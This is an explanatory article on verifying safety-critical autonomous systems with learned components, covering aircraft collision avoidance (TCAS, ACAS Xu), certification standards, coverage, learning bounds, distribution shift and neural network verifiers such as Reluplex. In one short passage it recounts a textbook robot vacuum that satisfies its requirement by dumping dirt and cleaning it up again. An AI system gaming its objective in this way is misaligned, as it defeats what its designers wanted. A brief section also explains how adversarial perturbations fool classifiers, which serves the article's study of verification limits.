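# Machine learning in the verification of safety-critical autonomous systems, and the difficulty of verifying learned components

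## What it means to verify an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Driverless cars and delivery drones are examples. The airliner computer that issues climb instructions to pilots when another aircraft approaches is a narrower one. Engineers call a system safety-critical if a wrong action can kill someone. Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data or simulated experience instead of hand-written rules. This has made verification harder, because some of the parts engineers must verify are now learned, but it has also given them new tools for verification.

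Before anyone can check a system against its requirements, the requirements must be written as a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. Validation is the separate task of showing that the requirements, and the assumptions behind them, suit the intended use. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) expresses verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validation, which it calls validity, as "Did I build the right system?" Certification is a decision by an authority, such as an aviation regulator, to formally accept that the evidence for a system's safety is sufficient.

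The developer of an autonomous car states an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to operate (dry motorways in daylight, say), and the evidence of safety covers only those conditions. Within them, verification ultimately concerns the closed loop, meaning the system and its environment acting on each other over time. A camera component that misses a pedestrian in one frame may do no harm if the car is slow and the next frame is right. A steering error too small to matter at any instant can also accumulate and put the car in the wrong lane after ten seconds. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that a collision results from a sequence of interactions, so analysts cannot find it by studying the system alone. Testing one component by itself is easier, though, and *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural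 Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) observed that most approaches of the time did this.

Lee and colleagues sort verification methods into two families. Formal verification uses a mathematical model of the system to prove, or check exhaustively, that a property holds in the model. A formal checker is sound if it never reports that a false property is true. A sound checker may still fail to find a proof, which leaves it unknown whether the property holds. The main difficulty is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of time steps, so people who use formal methods often simplify the model or check only part of the system.

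The other family of methods runs simulations and looks for failures, which works on much larger systems. Falsification is the directed version, which searches for a counterexample, a concrete input or sequence of events for which a required property fails. One genuine counterexample proves that the system violates the property, but failing to find one in ten million runs does not prove that the property always holds.

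### The form of a guarantee

Russell and colleagues write the general form of a verification theorem like this:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

For a system that keeps aircraft apart, φ would include how sharply the other aircraft can turn, how noisy the sensors are and how soon the pilot reacts, while ψ might be that the two aircraft never come too close. For ordinary software, φ is a fixed and known model of the machine that runs the program. A robot or a car operates in a world that its designer knows only in part, so its verification depends much more on φ.

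A theorem of this form can be correct and still mislead in two ways. First, φ may be false in the world, in which case the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Second, ψ may be the wrong requirement. In an example that Russell and colleagues take from a textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, which satisfies the requirement. The requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. The two faults can also combine, when a requirement is harmless as long as φ holds but becomes harmful once it does not.

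More proof does not fix a bad specification ψ. Verifying ψ itself would require a second formal statement of what people actually want, and no such statement exists. Russell and colleagues add that in ordinary software, too, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

### Where learning comes in

Designers also turn to learning because they lack knowledge. If nobody can write down in advance what every pedestrian looks like, a program that learns this from examples is attractive. Russell and colleagues point out that the same lack of knowledge makes verification harder. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees, roughly of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε". But these hold mostly in simple settings, such as when examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and even then impractically many samples are needed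 for the bound to be useful.

Most of the learned components in this field are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. In the aircraft networks described below, that function keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so a layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the layer's input and W and b are its weights and offsets. Training starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the output's error on examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This produces a fixed formula that no person wrote, and engineers cannot match its individual weights to any requirement.

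In reinforcement learning, a system learns its behaviour by trial and error instead of from worked examples. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim is to find a policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) with the largest expected total reward. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and improve the estimate over repeated trials.

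Machine learning can be part of the system under test, which is the system whose safety engineers are examining, or part of the tool they use to examine it. A learned component is a part of the system under test whose behaviour came from fitting to data or simulated experience. Lee and colleagues instead used learning in the tool. Their reinforcement learner controls a simulator's disturbances, which are anything random or outside the system's control, such as wind or sensor noise. Its reward favours likely sequences of events that bring two simulated aircraft dangerously close. A bad learned component can cause an accident directly, whereas a bad learned tool can contribute to one by leading engineers to trust an unsafe system.

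### The recurring example: aircraft collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last resort on board when every other means of keeping two aircraft apart has failed. A 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, led the US Congress to require it on airliners. In a booklet for installers and operators, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how the main version, TCAS II, works. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and computes their distance, altitude and rough bearing from the replies. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to get an approximate time to closest approach, known as tau. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 450 knots have a tau of 40 seconds.

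Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when tau falls to 40 seconds, alerting the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 25 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which gives an instruction about vertical speed, such as "climb" or "descend", but never orders a turn. Both advisories also require a similar test on altitude to be met. When the aircraft are closing slowly, TCAS uses fixed distances instead of tau. To choose a direction, it projects the other aircraft's path forward and compares an upward escape with a downward one. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that their manoeuvres complement each other.

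Studies of these systems usually measure failure by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A resolution advisory does not mean that one has happened, according to FAA slides from 2024. In the safety studies in the FAA booklet, TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, although it also causes a few that would not otherwise have happened.

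Both weaknesses of a φ–ψ guarantee have appeared in real accidents with TCAS. Its logic models a pilot who starts to follow the first resolution advisory within five seconds. According to the FAA booklet, pilots in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the displayed advisory, so φ was false. The designers responded by letting the next version reverse its advisories in more situations.

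The specification ψ can itself be wrong, as it was when an airliner on approach and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025. The airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS, "functioned as designed", according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The crew got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact, but no resolution advisory, which would have told them how to manoeuvre, because the design blocks those below about 900 feet on descent. The NTSB's full investigation report (2026) traces the limit to older technology, with which aircraft waiting on the ground triggered false instructions in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so designers could have reduced these alerts another way, but nobody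 adjusted the limit. It was one of many failures behind the accident, and checking the equipment against its specification would not have revealed it.

### ACAS X and its compressed tables

The intended successor to TCAS is a family of systems called ACAS X, with a variant named ACAS Xa for airliners. Its designers replaced the hand-written rules with an optimisation, which Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, with penalties for collisions and for disruptive alerts. Dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of the encounter, then computes the score of every advisory in every state on a grid:

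Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in each. In flight, the computer looks up the current state in the resulting table and issues the advisory with the highest score. Reinforcement learning estimates the same Q from trials, but here the algorithm computes it from a given model, so ACAS X is not a learned system. (The NTSB report describes the ACAS X algorithms as "machine learning-based", which is hard to reconcile with this account.) The standards for ACAS Xa were complete in 2018, and the NTSB found that no operational system had yet entered service.

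ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, can order turns. Its horizontal logic chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities, including the intruder's distance and direction, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advisory. The grid that Julian and colleagues used has 120 million states and 600 million scores, which take up over two gigabytes even after the designers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. Older avionics can hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

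Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the table. The network needed 2.4 megabytes and chose a different advisory in about 2% of states, but it took 50 times as long to run. They therefore split the job among 45 small networks, each covering one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. The difference is too small to call the networks safer. Julian and colleagues warned that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that a proof against collision from every starting position was still lacking.

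These networks and open-source imitations of them became standard test cases for verification research. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses a set inspired by early ACAS X prototypes, and *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calls its own version only "loosely modeled" on the real logic. Proofs about any of these networks therefore apply to stand-ins for the real system.

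It is unclear how closely the networks reproduce the tables they stand in for. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, state by state, in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where it orders a turn. A mismatch isn't necessarily dangerous, since a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as an error. Some of the gap may come from adjustments that Julian and colleagues made to the scores before training. Still, a 2% average error can hide a much larger one in the states where the advisory matters.

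Boniol and colleagues also built an exact alternative without learning, a decision diagram that reproduces every advisory in under three megabytes per table. It omits the scores, so it cannot yet handle several intruders at once. Because the copy is exact, they could use it to check the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks. Four of the ten fail on at least one table, including several that those researchers had proved for some of the networks. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether some of those proofs concerned the wrong ψ or the reference logic in the tables has a fault, which even an exact copy would reproduce.

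## Why learned components are harder to verify

The ACAS Xu networks are unusual among learned components because engineers can compare them with a complete reference, the tables. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images has no such reference. But even the ACAS Xu networks fit badly into the normal process for assuring safety-critical software.

For airborne software, that process follows the standard DO-178C, which aviation regulators accept as a basis for approval. It sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and Level D software 26. Engineers write high-level requirements, refine them until they are detailed enough to program from, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They then test against the requirements, measure how much of the code the tests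 exercised, and review the results. After a change, they use the same records to find what to check again. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has similar steps.

### From requirement to code

A trace is a record that links code to a requirement. It can be as simple as a comment that gives only the requirement's number, placed above a function, an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). Traces are useful because someone has to think about why the code is there. Code that engineers cannot trace to any requirement may do something nobody wanted, and if a requirement has no code, somebody probably forgot to implement it.

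A neural network's code is a short routine that multiplies and adds. Its behaviour is determined by its weights, which engineers cannot trace. Aravantinos and Diehl think the problem starts earlier, with the low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough to write code from "without further information". If engineers could break pedestrian detection down that far, they could program it by hand and would not need a network. On this view, the difficulty comes more from the tasks people give networks than from the networks themselves.

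As a substitute, Aravantinos and Diehl suggest treating the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings as the low-level requirements. Engineers would trace each image to a part of the domain, such as "roundabout" or "one-way street". These traces would document why each image is in the dataset, but they can't show what the network learned from it.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, from which programmers write code that reproduces its arithmetic. Nobody can trace the network's weights back to the high-level requirements, but Level D does not require this because it has no objectives for low-level requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the approach to Level C, which does have those objectives,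 and uses tests of the networks to show that they comply with the high-level requirements. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it means that most of the safety evidence comes from running the network on test data. Human review contributes little because, as Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge, people cannot judge whether the weights are accurate or consistent by reading them.

A trained network gives the same output for the same input unless its designers build in internal random variables, as Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*. Some accounts nevertheless attribute the difficulty of verification to randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for example, claims that a trained network breaks the assumption of repeatable outputs, which is usually wrong.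 It also quotes an aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". That link is statistical because the network's weights are learned from a sample of data, not derived directly from the requirement.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

An autopilot function that holds an aircraft at a selected altitude might be required to stay within 50 feet of that altitude, once the aircraft has reached it, in turbulence up to a stated strength. The controller receives both the actual and selected altitudes as inputs, and anyone with a flight log can compute whether it met the requirement.

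A pedestrian detector must report a pedestrian when, and only when, one is present, but its input is a grid of pixel values, and nobody can express "a pedestrian is present" in terms of pixels. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that functions like this may be "inherently unspecifiable", since "pedestrian" is a human category. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a pedestrian in formal logic as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs would require defining each of those words too. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" may come closer to what the designers meant, but according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), such substitutions never reach a fixed point.

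Developers still write requirements for learned components. An example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires the box that a detector draws around a pedestrian to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency-braking system, requires the detector to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the radar estimates less than four seconds to collision. Engineers can check both requirements, but only on images in which a person has already marked the pedestrians. In practice, the specification is the judgement of the people who labelled a finite set of images, and it does not cover anything outside that set.

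Partial specifications help somewhat. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which a system can use to discard some false detections. But a detector that never reports a pedestrian would also satisfy that rule. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists ways to specify perception components among the things specification languages still need.

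### What coverage measures

DO-178C calls for two kinds of coverage analysis. Engineers first check that the tests cover every requirement, then run the tests to see which parts of the code they exercise. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that a shortfall in the second kind, structural coverage, means either that requirements are missing or that the code has behaviour nobody specified. The FAA describes structural coverage analysis as a measure of how complete the tests are and as support for the claim that the software does nothing unintended.

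The measure becomes stricter at higher levels. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, and decision coverage requires them to make every decision come out both true and false. For Level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision affects the outcome on its own. Suppose a program blocks an advisory if the aircraft is descending and below 900 feet. One test makes both conditions true, and two more make one condition false at a time. With n conditions, as few as n + 1 tests can be enough, although there are 2ⁿ combinations. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the measure in detail.

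Structural coverage measures are almost uninformative for a neural network, because a layer such as h = max(0, Wx + b) runs the same few statements whatever the input is. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input achieved 100% code coverage. For this reason, *Runway Sign Classifier* excludes structural coverage of the network's code from its scope.

A natural fix is to treat each unit of the network as a decision. The units in these layers are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, and each is "on" if its weighted sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Suppose a network has 100 of them, and each is on for half of all inputs, independently of the others. With 15 random tests, there is a better than 99% chance that every unit is on at least once and off at least once. But those tests cover at most 15 of the 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible on-off patterns, and the network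 computes a separate linear formula for each pattern.

The figure of 10³⁰ is an upper limit, and small networks fall far below it. A single layer of 100 units with five inputs, the number each ACAS Xu network takes, can produce at most about 79 million patterns, which is still far more than fifteen.

Test coverage is more useful for a conventional program than for a neural network because a programmer wrote each branch for a reason, and a test can check the branch against that reason. A unit in a network has no requirement of its own, so switching it on and off doesn't confirm that any particular requirement is met. The number of paths alone does not explain the difference, since a conventional program with 100 independent if-statements also has 2¹⁰⁰ paths.

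For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held six workshops with Swedish automotive experts, who could not say what the complete test coverage that ISO 26262 requires would mean for a neural network. In a 2017 survey of 49 practitioners from several safety-critical industries, 29 agreed that their organisations found it particularly hard to verify and validate features based on machine learning, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared for it. The respondents were a convenience sample, mostly from Europe, and none considered themselves experts in machine learning. None of the papers that Borg and colleagues reviewed proposed a solution to the problem of specifying requirements.

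### How many examples are enough

If engineers cannot argue from the structure of a network, they can try to argue from its performance on examples. The simplest guarantee in learning theory applies to a predictor that makes no errors on its training examples. Suppose that training picks one predictor from a finite set H, and that the m examples are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in service. A predictor whose true error rate exceeds ε gets all m examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such predictors, so the probability that any of them gets a perfect score is below |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

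m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the probability that a perfect score conceals an error rate above ε is at most δ.

A network with a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has at most 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. For an error rate of one in a million, the bound requires about 2 × 10¹³ independent examples. δ hardly matters, since even δ = one in a billion adds only 21 to the 22 million. A camera that records 30 frames a second would need over 20,000 years to collect that many frames, and successive frames are far from independent.

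This bound gives a number of examples that suffices, and networks often perform well on new data after training on far fewer. Tighter modern bounds replace ln|H| with a smaller quantity, such as the length of the shortest compressed description of the trained network that engineers can find, or a measure of how far training moved the weights from a distribution chosen before seeing the data. These bounds can cut the numerator by orders of magnitude, but for a predictor without errors, the required number of examples still grows as 1/ε. Even if engineers freeze a network and test it on fresh examples, which amounts to setting |H| = 1, they need ln(1/δ)/ε of them. For 95% confidence in an error rate below one in a million, they need three million independent examples without an error.

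Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues put the tolerable rate of dangerous failures for the most critical systems at around 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of operation. They contrast this with the 99% accuracy that is considered excellent in much of machine learning. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an error on a single video frame rarely causes an accident, but at 30 frames a second, 99% accuracy still means about a thousand errors an hour.

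All these bounds also apply to the average over a distribution, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user at night and still meet its target if such images are rare enough in the data.

### When the world differs from the data

The bounds assume that the examples come from the distribution that the system will face in service, and this assumption often fails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of failure, using p(x) for the distribution of inputs and p(y | x) for the distribution of correct answers given an input:

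| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | Snow falls on a city where all the training images show summer |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | A car moves to a city with many more cyclists |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | p(x) | A new law changes what a road marking means |

A shift can come from something ordinary, such as a closed bridge that sends a car through a tunnel. *PCICF* (2025), a study of how to classify pedestrian crossings, takes an example from the automotive standard ISO 21448, in which a detection algorithm ignored a skateboard because it moved faster than the pedestrians in the training data. The algorithm had come to depend on pedestrians being slow because they were slow in the data, although nobody had written that as a rule.

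The closed loop can shift the network's inputs even when the outside world has not changed. For example, a lane-keeping network may be trained on recordings of careful human drivers, whose cars are nearly always in the middle of the lane. A small steering error then moves the car off centre, where the network has fewer training examples and its next error is likely to be larger. Measuring the network's accuracy on recorded images does not reveal this problem.

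*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) argues that methods should handle shifted inputs when possible and reject them otherwise. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the braking system's detector must reject false positive inputs that do not resemble the training data, so someone has to define what counts as resembling it.

Declaring an operational design domain is meant to settle in advance where the evidence applies, but the declaration is itself hard to write. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that experts can often state the range of a single quantity, such as altitude. The relations between quantities are much harder, especially when they depend on something like the weather. They therefore derive the domain from recordings. Each recorded condition xᵢ contributes a bell-shaped score αᵢ(x),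 which equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. The scores combine as

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

and a condition x counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. This gives a precise boundary that anyone can recompute from the same data. It also means that the domain has the same gaps as the recordings, and that it covers only the quantities somebody thought to record.

Adversarial inputs, which someone has constructed to make a network fail, show a different limit of testing. Suppose an image classifier computes a weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ over an image's pixels. If an attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount η, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum moves by η · Σ|wᵢ|. Over a hundred thousand pixels, changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a different answer. Similar attacks work on deep networks because these networks are close enough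 to linear over small distances.

A network can have an excellent average score and still fail on adversarial inputs, because random sampling almost never produces them. These inputs matter for safety even without an attacker, since they show that a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on another that looks identical to a person. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so small changes have much less room to accumulate than they do across the pixels of an image. The practitioners whom Borg and colleagues surveyed considered adversarial attacks slightly less urgent than the other challenges.

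### Retraining and old evidence

When engineers repair a conventional program, they change a few lines, and traceability links show which requirements and tests those lines affect. Most of the evidence about the rest of the program remains valid. Engineers usually repair a network by adding examples and training it again. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which a network that fails verification goes back to the data stage or the training stage.

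Retraining can change every weight, so it produces a new function. A network retrained to recognise skateboards may become worse at something it used to do well, and engineers have no trace to show them where to look. Strictly speaking, earlier test results and proofs apply only to the previous network. Engineers can rerun automated tests easily, but repeating a proof, a road trial or an expert analysis takes more effort.

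Aravantinos and Diehl say that developers should use the final test set only once, when they plan no further changes. If developers check the score after each round of training and keep the best network, the test set has in effect become part of the training data. The calculation with |H| = 1 then no longer applies, and they need new test examples.

It can even be hard to tell exactly which network the evidence is about. Training results depend on the random seed and on software and hardware versions, and Aravantinos and Diehl warn that developers easily lose track of which dataset version they used. Borg and colleagues found similar advice in a 2006 book on neural networks in aerospace, which recommended putting the training data and learning algorithms under the same version control as the design.

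Moving a trained network from an engineer's workstation to an aircraft's computer is easier to handle than retraining it. Rounding can differ between the two machines, and in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c is not always equal to a + (b + c). In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) therefore limit how far the on-board copy may differ from the original. If the requirement allows a maximum error of 10 metres and the trained network stays within 8 metres on the test data, the copy may differ from it by up to 2 metres. In their industrial examples, the copies could keep the required properties even at reduced numerical precision. The method works because the copy is supposed to compute the same function as the original, so a small error limit can't cover retraining, which is meant to change that function.

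### What conventional software shares

Engineers have never fully verified most conventional software either. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that, for ordinary avionics programs, drawing conclusions about quality without testing every possible input "is fraught with danger". They added that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, which is partly why the industry relies on structural coverage. Conventional specifications can also be wrong, as when the TCAS altitude limit proved wrong over the Potomac.

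Several of the difficulties above also arise in components that are not learned. A hand-written pedestrian detector would lack a complete specification too, and it would do badly in conditions that its developers had not foreseen. Structural coverage fails for the ACAS X tables, which are not learned, in much the same way as it does for a network. A few tests exercise all of the short look-up code, but the behaviour depends on hundreds of millions of stored numbers.

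An engineer can look up a single score in the tables, recompute it from the model of the encounter and correct it without changing the others. In a network, changing a single weight can alter the output in many states at once. Learned components are especially hard to verify because engineers can't divide the job into small parts, check each one and keep the results when another part changes.

Learning also changes the grounds for trusting a component in untested situations. In a conventional program, a person has usually reasoned about a whole class of cases and written a rule for it, and a reviewer can check that reasoning. For a neural network, the grounds are that the new case resembles the training data, which is much harder to check.

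On the other hand, a fixed network is mathematically simpler than most programs. The ACAS Xu networks perform only additions, multiplications and comparisons with zero, in a fixed number and order. Researchers can therefore try to prove properties of the whole function without first dividing it into parts that a person can understand.

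## Proving properties of a neural network

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a region of allowed outputs, and tries to determine whether every input in the first region produces an output in the second. For an ACAS Xu network, the input region might contain every encounter in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and closing, and the allowed outputs might be everything except "clear of conflict".

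Most verifiers search for a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. If the verifier rules out every counterexample, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before it finds a counterexample or completes a proof.

### Bounds and splits

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. It holds because y is the absolute value of x and so lies in [0, 1], but a verifier has to prove this from the weights alone.

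Interval bound propagation, the least computationally demanding method, calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x, and each ReLU therefore outputs a value in [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. This result is sound because it contains the true range, but an upper limit of 2 doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5. The limit is too high because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent, although no single x makes both equal to 1.

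Splitting the input region at zero solves the problem. For x in [0, 1], the first ReLU gives [0, 1] and the second gives exactly 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the first gives exactly 0 and the second gives [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. Both halves meet the requirement, so the whole region does. The general procedure, called branch and bound, computes limits for a region and, if they are too loose to show whether the requirement holds, cuts the region in two and repeats on each part.

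Better limits save splits. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, which gives the exact upper limit without any split. Such methods, known as linear bound propagation, track how each quantity depends on the input. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, so the verifier still has to split. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound, running on graphics processors.

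A verifier can also split on a ReLU instead of on the input, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Fixing the state of every ReLU reduces the network to a single linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear equations and inequalities, then gives an exact answer. With unlimited time, such a verifier always determines whether the property holds.

### The worst case

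Verifying a neural network can take an enormous amount of time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but finding one is as hard as solving any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

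The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not q" is 1 − q, and a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding up n clauses gives n only if they all hold. A verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches n has therefore solved the puzzle.

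The remaining step is to restrict the network's inputs to 0 and 1, since they can also take values in between. Katz and colleagues print an extra term to exclude those values, but it allows x = 0.5. This is easy to fix because, for x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) equals zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero for each input excludes everything in between.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, too many for any computer to try every on-off pattern. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest possible networks, and a trained network may be far easier to verify. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, whereas the puzzle networks need one for every letter, so it has far fewer possible patterns. In practice, NP-completeness means that nobody can promise in advance how long a proof will take.

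### The ACAS Xu proofs

Before 2017, verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues set out to verify an early prototype of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and produces one score per advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, unlike in the tables described earlier, where the highest score is best.

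The program Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the same two-ReLU function as above, looking for an x in [0, 1] that makes y at least 0.5. All values start at zero. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, which requires the first ReLU's output to be 0.5 too. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which makes x 0.5 as well. The second ReLU now has input −0.5 and output 0, which is consistent, so Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting on either ReLU.

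On the real networks, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that once they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits on the other variables determined the rest. Given eight simple problems and a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

They then checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on up to 45. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

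| No. | Property | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | With an intruder close ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
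| 4 | The same, with the intruder flying away at a lower speed | Proved for 42 | 3 hours |
| 5 | With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| 6 | With an intruder far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7 | With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timeout | – |
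| 8 | With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 | 11 hours |
| 9 | With a nearby intruder, the advisory is "strong left" even after a previous "weak right" | Proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 | With a far-away intruder, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 6 hours |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and left five open, after about ten days of computing.

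The counterexamples had different causes. Property 2 failed because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable, so the fault was in the requirement. For property 8, they found an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

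Some of the proofs cover very small regions of the input space. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is within about three degrees of straight ahead, both aircraft are fast and their headings are almost exactly opposite, which is roughly one part in 40 million of the space's volume. The region is small because the designers chose it for its danger, and volume is a poor measure of importance, but the proof does not cover the encounters around it. Property 7 covers the entire input space of one network, and is among the properties that Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove.

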